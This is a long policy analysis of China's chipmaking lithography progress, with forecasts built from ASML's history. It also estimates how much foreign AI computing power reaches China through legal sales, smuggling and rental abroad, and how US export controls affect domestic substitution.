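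Factories get past the limit by multipatterning. They print widely spaced lines, etch them, then print more lines in the gaps, up to about four times for the finest layers. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so a machine that exposes 300 wafers an hour finishes only 75 an hour if a layer needs four exposures. Each exposure also adds a chance of printing a line in the wrong place. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and 99.5% of dies survive each exposure. With one exposure per layer, 95% of dies survive all ten layers, and with four, 82% do. Some factories replace part of the repeated printing with extra deposition and etching, which suits China's strengths, but those steps also take time and can fail.

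EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With a numerical aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a limit of about 10 nanometres, so one exposure can replace several. The light is hard to produce and steer. Every second, a laser turns 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each about 0.025 millimetres wide, into plasma at around 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss needs months to make the mirrors. ASML's newest model checks and corrects the position of the table carrying the wafer 20,000 times a second, to within a nanometre.

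ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. ASML also relies on about 5,100 suppliers. The knowledge needed to build its machines is tacit knowledge of the kind the Gillis describe, and it is divided among thousands of companies as well as among individual engineers.

### Five milestones

News reports often say that a country "has" a machine, which can refer to any of five stages:

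| Milestone | What has happened | ASML's EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A machine performs its basic function in tests | 2001 |
| First delivery | A chipmaker has received one | 2006 |
| Use in a factory | A chipmaker makes chips for sale with it | 2019 |
| Volume | Many machines make advanced chips in quantity, at an acceptable yield | 2020, for 5-nanometre chips |
| Parity | The machines are as good as the leader's current ones | ASML is the leader |

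ASML took 13 years to get from its first delivery to chips on sale. Some products never succeed. The Chinese company SMEE, founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, had a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold hardly any machines. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia about seeing an SMEE machine that still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

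### Building a forecast from ASML's history

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026) estimates when China will reach volume production. For immersion DUV, this means large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese machines, and for EUV, production at 5 nanometres or better. The forecast measures how long ASML or the whole industry took to get from an early milestone to that point, then adds that time to the year China reached a similar milestone.

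| Target | What ASML or the industry did | Years | Matching date in China | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV | First research machine (1988) to 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first similar machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV | ASML's 2007 models to a 7 nm-capable machine (2015) | 8 | Prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
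| DUV | ASML's 2007 models to 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV | Industry consortium (1997) to 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | National plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV | Same | 23 | Serious development, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV | 2008 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV | 2006 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

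AI Futures Project concludes that a forecast should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who predicts either in the 2020s needs a strong argument.

The ranges mostly reflect doubt about how far China has come, rather than how fast it will progress, because every row assumes the speed of ASML or its industry. If China went twice as fast from its 2025 prototypes, the forecasts would become 2029 to 2031 for immersion DUV and 2031 to 2032 for EUV. Even then, Chinese lithography would arrive too late to affect how many copies of a Mythos-class model China can run by the end of 2028. The chips for that would have to be made on imported machines or come from abroad.

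The estimates also depend on which dates are used. The interval behind the 2033 forecast ends when ASML shipped a capable machine, three years before TSMC used such machines for 7-nanometre production, so the forecast describes an earlier milestone than the others. For EUV, AI Futures Project counts from 1997, but *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the fundamental research from 1981. Leaving out those 16 years is reasonable, since Chinese engineers can read the results. The DUV intervals may be too long, because ASML had little reason to hurry towards 7 nanometres in 2007, when chipmakers were far from needing it, whereas Chinese chipmakers want it now.

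### Reasons to expect China to be faster or slower

AI Futures Project lists many reasons to depart from the base rate but doesn't convert them into years. Several concern technical knowledge that China already has or could get. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's experiments with xenon and go straight to tin. They can take apart the DUV machines that China already owns, and Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times.

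Hiring probably matters more. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people as the most important input China lacked for making chip equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. People familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers.

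China also has more money and a more certain market than ASML had. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. Chinese demand might exceed 100 EUV machines a year, whereas early demand for ASML's was in the tens. AI systems could speed up the software and simulation work, though AI Futures Project considers the size of this effect very uncertain. A Tsinghua University team is also developing a different EUV source, based on a particle accelerator, which could shorten the wait if it works but is at an early stage.

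On the other hand, a lithography machine improves only when a capable chipmaker runs real wafers through it and reports the faults. ASML had TSMC, Samsung and Intel to do this, and all three also invested in the company. SMIC is smaller and less experienced, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step. SMIC has also had good reason to avoid Chinese machines as long as it could use ASML's. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine.

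Export controls have weakened that reluctance. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and CXMT have kept testing various kinds of domestic equipment despite significant yield losses. This gives Chinese toolmakers practice they would not get in an open market.

Suppliers may be harder to replace. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders when EUV development began, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of universities and state institutes. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon had decades of experience in lithography and still failed to bring EUV machines to market.

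### Immersion DUV since July 2026

About a month after the forecast appeared, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* was first to report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. It was founded in August 2023, is owned by two state shareholders and has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked firm behind the 2025 prototype. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered the first five and that chip factories were validating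 them.

The news shows that China can build an immersion machine good enough for a chipmaker to accept for testing. It also came ahead of schedule, since the Financial Times had reported in 2025 that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest. But five machines barely count as mass production, given that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

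The speed of the Chinese machines matters as much as their number. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, notes that nobody has disclosed how fast they work or how accurately they align layers, while ASML's process up to 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nanometres. If the Chinese machines processed 140 wafers an hour, the 20 planned for 2027 would do the work of eight or nine of ASML's. Reuters' source said the Chinese machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's models.

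HotHardware reports that the machines still contain critical parts from foreign suppliers, most notably Japanese ones. Chinese companies also supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion machines (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). The machines would therefore help China if the Netherlands stopped selling or servicing ASML's, but much less if Japan also withheld parts and chemicals.

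The news shifts the June forecast for volume production at 7 nanometres by only a year in either direction. AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are already that good, China has reached ASML's 2009 level, from which ASML needed another six to nine years. That gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than the original 2033 to 2036. If the machines are no better than ASML's of 2007, the same method gives 2034 to 2037, one year later than the original. Data from SMIC's tests would settle which comparison is right, but SMIC has not published any.

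Other forecasts seem to disagree with this one, partly because they concern different things. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years. China could meet that forecast by 2031 with machines that make 28-nanometre chips well and 7-nanometre chips badly. In a recent Chinese journal article, prominent academics and executives of Chinese chip companies proposed that the country's next five-year plan, which runs to 2030, aim for stable production at 14 nanometres but only trial operation of an all-Chinese 7-nanometre line. Their target puts volume production at 7 nanometres in the 2030s, even though they had every reason to be ambitious.

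Aishengna's machines might increase the supply of AI chips sooner than that. Even an advanced chip has many layers with coarser patterns. A factory can print those layers on Chinese machines and reserve its ASML machines for the finest layers. Whether SMIC will do this depends on how reliable the new machines turn out to be.

### EUV: light but no chips

The Chinese EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and had about 100 recent graduates taking components apart and putting them back together. The team had the most difficulty with optics like those from Zeiss.

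This was a surprise. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, Fouquet had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine. The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, but neither date refers to volume production. If the prototype made its first working chips in 2030 and China reached volume production in 2038, both the people close to the project and AI Futures Project would have been right.

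Reuters compared the 2030 date with the decade that analysts had expected China to need "to match the West on chips". These are different milestones, since the 2030 date is only for the prototype's first chips. ASML told Reuters that it had its first working prototype in 2001 and that commercial chips followed in 2019. At that pace, a 2025 prototype would lead to commercial chips in 2043. AI Futures Project gets earlier dates because it compares the Chinese machine to ASML's demonstration models of 2006 to 2008, which may overrate a machine that depends on salvaged parts.

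In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90% of it is Chinese-made, and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's first EUV model for volume production had a source of about 250 watts and could process about 125 wafers an hour. Halving the light's power doubles the exposure time, so with a 15-watt source that machine would process perhaps eight to twelve wafers an hour. ASML's newer sources are at least twice as powerful as the 250-watt one. The Chinese source would also have to run for months without breaking down.

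If the company's claim is true, it weakens the argument that a Chinese EUV source must depend on salvaged foreign parts. It does not solve the optics problem, because the light source is only one component of the machine.

### Premature claims and overconfident dismissals

Much of the confusion about Chinese lithography comes from mistaking one milestone for another. In September 2024, TrendForce relayed reports that a new Chinese DUV machine could make chips of "8 nanometers and below". The 8 nanometres was the machine's alignment error, and the finest lines it could print were about 65 nanometres wide. Zafar's *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking* took the Chinese industry ministry's announcement as a sign that the country was far behind. In March 2025, a rumour spread that China would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026, which heise online's *Lithography systems* judged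 unrealistic. In October 2026, China was still showing prototypes of the light source.

Chinese organisations have reasons to encourage such stories. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention and money by announcing breakthroughs. It gives the example of a machine from Hangzhou that draws circuits with a beam of electrons, supposedly to a precision of 0.6 nanometres. Even if that precision is real, the machine is far too slow for mass production because it draws point by point.

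A record of exaggeration also makes it easy to dismiss real progress. Before the DUV news of July 2026, CSIS wrote that the efforts of Chinese lithography companies "have not meaningfully narrowed the gap". That was defensible as a statement about parity, but anyone who took it to mean that no Chinese immersion machine was near delivery was wrong within a year. In October 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quoted the EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho, who had yet to hear of anyone using an earlier Chinese DUV machine in mass production, though it had caused a stir. His remark is a fair reply to a claim about volume, but it doesn't show whether chipmakers are now testing a better machine.

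Forecasters make the same mistake when they leave terms undefined. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that "pre-commercial" could have described ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. The headline of James's article about Aishengna errs in the other direction, saying that a viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometre chips will be ready by 2038. That is the latest of AI Futures Project's four DUV dates, three years after its central estimate.

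### Expert panels and crowds

RAND, an American research institute, compared forecasts of Chinese lithography from an open online crowd with those from a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, learn how the others reasoned and then revise their own. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd estimated the chance that, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour. Machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations did not count. The crowd's final estimate, in November 2024, was 37%.

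No such machine is known to have existed by the deadline. Aishengna's production became public almost seven months later, and no speed was published for its machines, so even they might not have qualified. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) summarises RAND's May 2026 comparison of expert and crowd forecasts. Both groups named similar factors, but the experts were slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had.

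This is weak evidence for preferring experts. Only one of the two questions had reached its deadline, and a panel that gave low odds to every Chinese breakthrough would have done well on it without knowing anything about lithography. The crowd's answer was not clearly wrong either, since an event with a 37% chance usually doesn't happen. RAND's wording is more useful than the result because it sets a minimum speed and excludes prototypes, which prevents most of the confusion between milestones.

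The second question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), is still open. A yes requires a machine that can process at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030. If the ratio of source power to wafers per hour were the same as in ASML's first volume-production model, the machine would need a light source of about 180 watts, twelve times as powerful as Langdao Silex's. Its optics and other parts would also have to work.

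## Counting the foreign supply that still gets through

Chinese AI developers can get computing power without waiting for a Chinese EUV machine. Most of it probably comes from foreign chips that they bought legally, obtained through smugglers or rent abroad. All of this is leakage, meaning foreign supply that still reaches an excluded country.

Some supply gets through a cut-off because higher prices reward people who obtain the original product as well as those who build a substitute, and obtaining the original is usually much quicker. AI processors are small and valuable, and companies in many countries own them. Governments also leave gaps deliberately. They may want to deny a rival the best chips while still selling it others, or to keep something to trade in the next negotiation.

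A forecaster should count leaked chips separately from home-made ones, even though both do the same arithmetic. A Chinese company that trains a good model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia has shown what its researchers can do with those chips, not that China can manage without Nvidia. If Washington closes every gap in its export controls, a country that relied on leaked chips will have to start building the substitute that a country making its own chips already has.

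### American chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Each version of the American export rules has left Chinese companies something to buy or rent. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 in China, so it made the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but had slower links. A year later, BIS restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's calculating speed but high memory bandwidth.

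The 2023 expansion also covered Chinese companies abroad. Since November of that year, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026. But a Singaporean or Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

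US export policy then changed several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It also restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. An exporter could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to US customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test samples before export.

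*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule on rented computing power that BIS released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre, or a group of linked ones, can provide the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s before the requirement applies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Data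 centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

### How much computing power comes from each source

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the computing power that Chinese companies had in early 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at these estimates, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Estimate | 90% range | If the source dries up |
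|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Existing chips keep working |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Existing chips keep working |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Existing chips keep working, but Nvidia won't service them |
| Foreign chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Access ends |
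| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

On these figures, leakage supplied about 68% of China's AI computing power, and Chinese companies' own chips supplied about 32%. The 32% overstates how far China has replaced foreign suppliers, because more than three-quarters of it comes from Huawei's Ascend chips, which used stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

A day later, ChinaTalk published a separate estimate, also about 2.8 million, based on how much computing Chinese developers would need for their models and users. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, so the agreement lends some support to the total. It doesn't help determine how much of the total came from smuggling or rental, because the second estimate was based on computing needs rather than a count of chips.

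**Legal purchases.** More than four-fifths of the legally bought computing power came from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export rules. Most of this supply therefore resulted from where BIS set the limits, and better enforcement would not have stopped it. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running a trained model.

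Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Huang said in October 2025 that the share had fallen to zero, but he was presumably describing sales at that moment, not over the whole year.

The H200 licences of 2026 added little. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November, while Beijing was holding up a shipment of about 600,000 more in Hong Kong. A week later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, disclosed that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At $40,000 each, about the price of Nvidia's newer B300, that would be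 60,000 chips. Grunewald's figure may therefore be somewhat low, or some of the chips sold may not have reached the mainland. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia has halted these shipments, and Kress gave no reason and had no current plans to resume them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It starts from cases described by prosecutors and journalists, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Half of that comes from a single case involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The list also omits any smuggling that went undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10%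 to 80% plausible. If 300,000 chips were 80% of the trade, the total would be 375,000, and if they were 10%, it would be 3 million. Epoch AI reached its estimate after discounting doubtful cases and adding evidence about dealers inside China.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is much lower than Epoch AI's, but the two estimates are closer in the number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips belonged to Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. The rough agreement on chip numbers is only weak confirmation, because both estimates drew on the same earlier work by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

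A dispute over one company shows how hard it is to count more accurately. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the other 50,000 went to China, they account for more than a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases.

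Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Huang said for years that there was no evidence of it, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not estimate the quantity.

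**Rental.** Wang estimates that data centres abroad provide roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures give a share of 36%, with a range wide enough to make the two estimates compatible. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

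Nobody outside the industry can check these numbers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power.

ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for training large models, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. One reader replied that the delay should hardly matter, and that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since nearly all the traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has since said that losing access to advanced computing power could slow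 the development of a future model.

### Why the losses do not simply add up

If one source closes, buyers turn to others, so the net loss is smaller than the amount that source supplied. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, and smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. Black-market demand seemed to fall once Washington lifted the ban.

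The same could happen with rental. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that a rule covering only data centres abroad would encourage Chinese firms to rent from data centres in the United States instead. The November rule has this limit. If Chinese firms did switch, American officials could at least monitor the data centres more easily and order them to stop serving a customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would let BIS control rental both at home and abroad.

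A strict rule on renting computing power can also do more harm within a year than an equally strict rule on selling chips, because renters lose their computing power the day their contract ends. A sales ban stops a country's stock of chips from growing, but the chips it already owns keep running, and their owners fall behind gradually as newer chips appear elsewhere.

### What happened after the November rule

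The new rule gives an unusually direct test of how much Chinese companies depended on leaked supply. If the Institute for Progress was right, these companies stood to gain the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s through rental in 2027, about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If Huawei doubled its output in 2027, the extra chips would make up for only about half of the lost rental growth.

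Companies reacted within days. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the next day that his company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

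The loan and the deliveries are better evidence than the speeches. An executive who warns of delays may be lobbying or preparing shareholders for disappointing results. Bankers and server makers lose business when they stop lending or delivering, so they presumably took the rule seriously.

Chinese suppliers had little to offer in the short term. The Maybank analyst said SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The capacity figure is only a rough guide to AI chip supply, because SMIC also makes many older kinds of chips, but the waiting times are for AI processors. The analyst expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax might have to rent computing capacity from these rivals.

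Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported that shares in four Chinese chip designers fell, three to their lowest level since listing, after a US rule against Nvidia's chips. The rule restricted a competitor, but it also made it harder for designers without American approval to use foreign foundries and packaging companies. Biren, one of the four, said it had already moved to domestic suppliers, but any designer that does so competes for the same limited capacity. The share prices suggest that investors worried more about whether the designers could get their chips made than about whether they could sell them, although prices can fall over a few days for many reasons.

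Analysts quoted in Chinese state media were more hopeful about running models than about training them. In the Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) cites one who thinks Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do many of the jobs that companies had planned for the H200. Another accepted that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

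All of this happened in under three weeks. It shows that Chinese companies had been relying on rented chips and that domestic factories had little spare capacity to replace them, but three weeks is far too short to test the relocation claim. If an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, as JP Morgan estimates, a wafer that SMIC started on the day the rule took effect will become a finished chip in July 2027. So the lack of extra Chinese chips in December 2026 is not evidence that the rule won't lead to more of them.

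Most of the computing power that Chinese customers stood to lose was also still available. Data centres that already served them could continue until February while applying for licences, and nobody knows how many BIS will grant. The early reactions mainly reflected what companies expected to happen. They are also hard to attribute to the rule alone, because Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments became public in the same week and, under pressure from Congress, the company was tightening its checks on customers.

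Better evidence should arrive during 2027. If rental prices for computing power in China rise sharply and stay high, Chinese companies have lost capacity they could not replace. If prices rise and then fall while Huawei's deliveries grow, domestic chips may be filling the gap. If prices hardly move, the most likely explanation is that licences, smuggling or American data centres have kept foreign supply flowing.

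### Why other governments decide how much leaks

The United States claims legal authority over advanced chips wherever they are, but it depends on other governments to see where they go. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of electricity, in a country whose data centres have only a few hundred in total. Thai officials were well placed to notice this, since they could check whether such a data centre existed. In Singapore, prosecutors have accused the chief executive of Aperia, an Nvidia partner, of running a smuggling operation, which he denies. American prosecutors would have found it much harder to bring that case without Singapore's help.

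These governments have mixed incentives. A data centre that serves ByteDance brings investment and jobs to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government bears little of the risk that worries US officials. Allied protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. The November rule avoids a worldwide licensing system, but it singles out five countries and exempts American-owned companies there. Local data-centre companies may therefore see it as favouring their American competitors. If their governments agree, those governments could check less carefully.

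One reluctant government can undo much of what the others achieve, particularly with smuggled chips. Suppose equal numbers of chips are smuggled through five countries, and four of them stop the trade completely. Smuggling falls by 80% if the smugglers in those four give up, but hardly at all if they move to the fifth. Rental is harder to move because the chips need buildings, power and cooling, which a new host country would take time to provide. A few cooperative governments in South-East Asia could therefore cut rental substantially, but cutting smuggling as much would require many more governments to cooperate.

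American policy may not stay strict for long, either. Senators of both parties condemned smuggling and remote access at Huang's hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the day before, considered a middle path more likely than either robust enforcement or a purely transactional approach to China. A middle path would still allow considerable leakage. If the November rule stopped three-quarters of the rental that the Institute for Progress projected for the end of 2027, Chinese companies would still be renting the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, about four-fifths of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

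## Asking whether the substitute would have come anyway

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It was already designing AI chips before 2022, although supporters of the relocation claim treat the Ascend chips as a result of the American controls. If Huawei would have made 1 million under continued trade, the controls caused only the other 500,000. If it would have made 2 million, because it could have used TSMC's factories and Korean memory, the controls reduced Chinese production. Forecasters can't observe the counterfactual (what would have happened without the controls), so they have to estimate it from plans that predate the controls, firms the controls didn't cover, and what buyers do when a government lifts a control.

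### The case for selling

As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and rewriting it for another chip takes time and money. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang and others therefore argue that sales keep China dependent, while restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Sales to its new customers would then fund Huawei's next chip. Castro adds that Huawei's executives credit American policy with part of the company's growth.

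In 2026, however, Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory rather than customers, so extra buyers mainly raise the price of its chips. It can invest the profits in research and in its suppliers, but those investments take years to increase chip production.

Chipmaking machines are a stronger example. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic machines, because they had to compete with the best in the world. This fits SMIC's long reluctance to use Chinese lithography machines. The essay predicts that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to run with half of its tools Chinese-made, even without government support, which it says was inconceivable in 2022. An industry insider quoted in the essay calls the switch the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".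 But the essay relies on its author's judgement of what the factories would otherwise have done, because no group of Chinese factories escaped the controls to serve as a comparison.

### What Beijing wanted before 2022

The usual reply is that China would have replaced foreign chips anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for chip companies in 2014. A year later, its industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the five-year plan that began in 2016 made technological self-reliance a national priority. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that by May 2024 China had announced its third round of state investment in chips in a decade.

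Evidence from just before 2022 is harder to interpret because American restrictions had already begun. The Commerce Department put the memory maker Jinhua on its Entity List in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, which meant American companies needed a licence to sell them certain goods. China's 2021 five-year plan repeated the goal of self-reliance, and 55% of the world's chip patent applications in 2021–22 were Chinese, according to ITIF (2024), the think tank that Castro heads. The plan and many of the patent applications came before the October 2022 controls but after Huawei's listing, so they could be partly a response to that listing.

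China's chip production also fell far short of the government's ambitions. In 2021, factories in China made only about a sixth of the chips the country used, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. American Affairs rejects the common view that China has always pursued self-reliance aggressively, at least in chips. The two accounts are compatible, because the government already had the goal and the money, and the controls made companies more willing to buy what it wanted them to. China would then have built substitutes even without the controls, and the dispute is about how much the controls speed this up.

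### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200 partly tested whether sales keep China dependent. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but few arrived. In July 2026 the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). When the first deliveries came in August, each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

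By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 Nvidia chips, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong still awaited Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. In July, officials had reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running models.

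The H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing gave up equal about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, counting each H200 as one H100 because they have the same peak arithmetic speed. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see this as a sign that China is not putting a race to build the most capable AI above every other goal. They also blame earlier American restrictions for pushing China towards self-sufficiency. But a government that turns away better chips to help Huawei can create a protected market without American restrictions.

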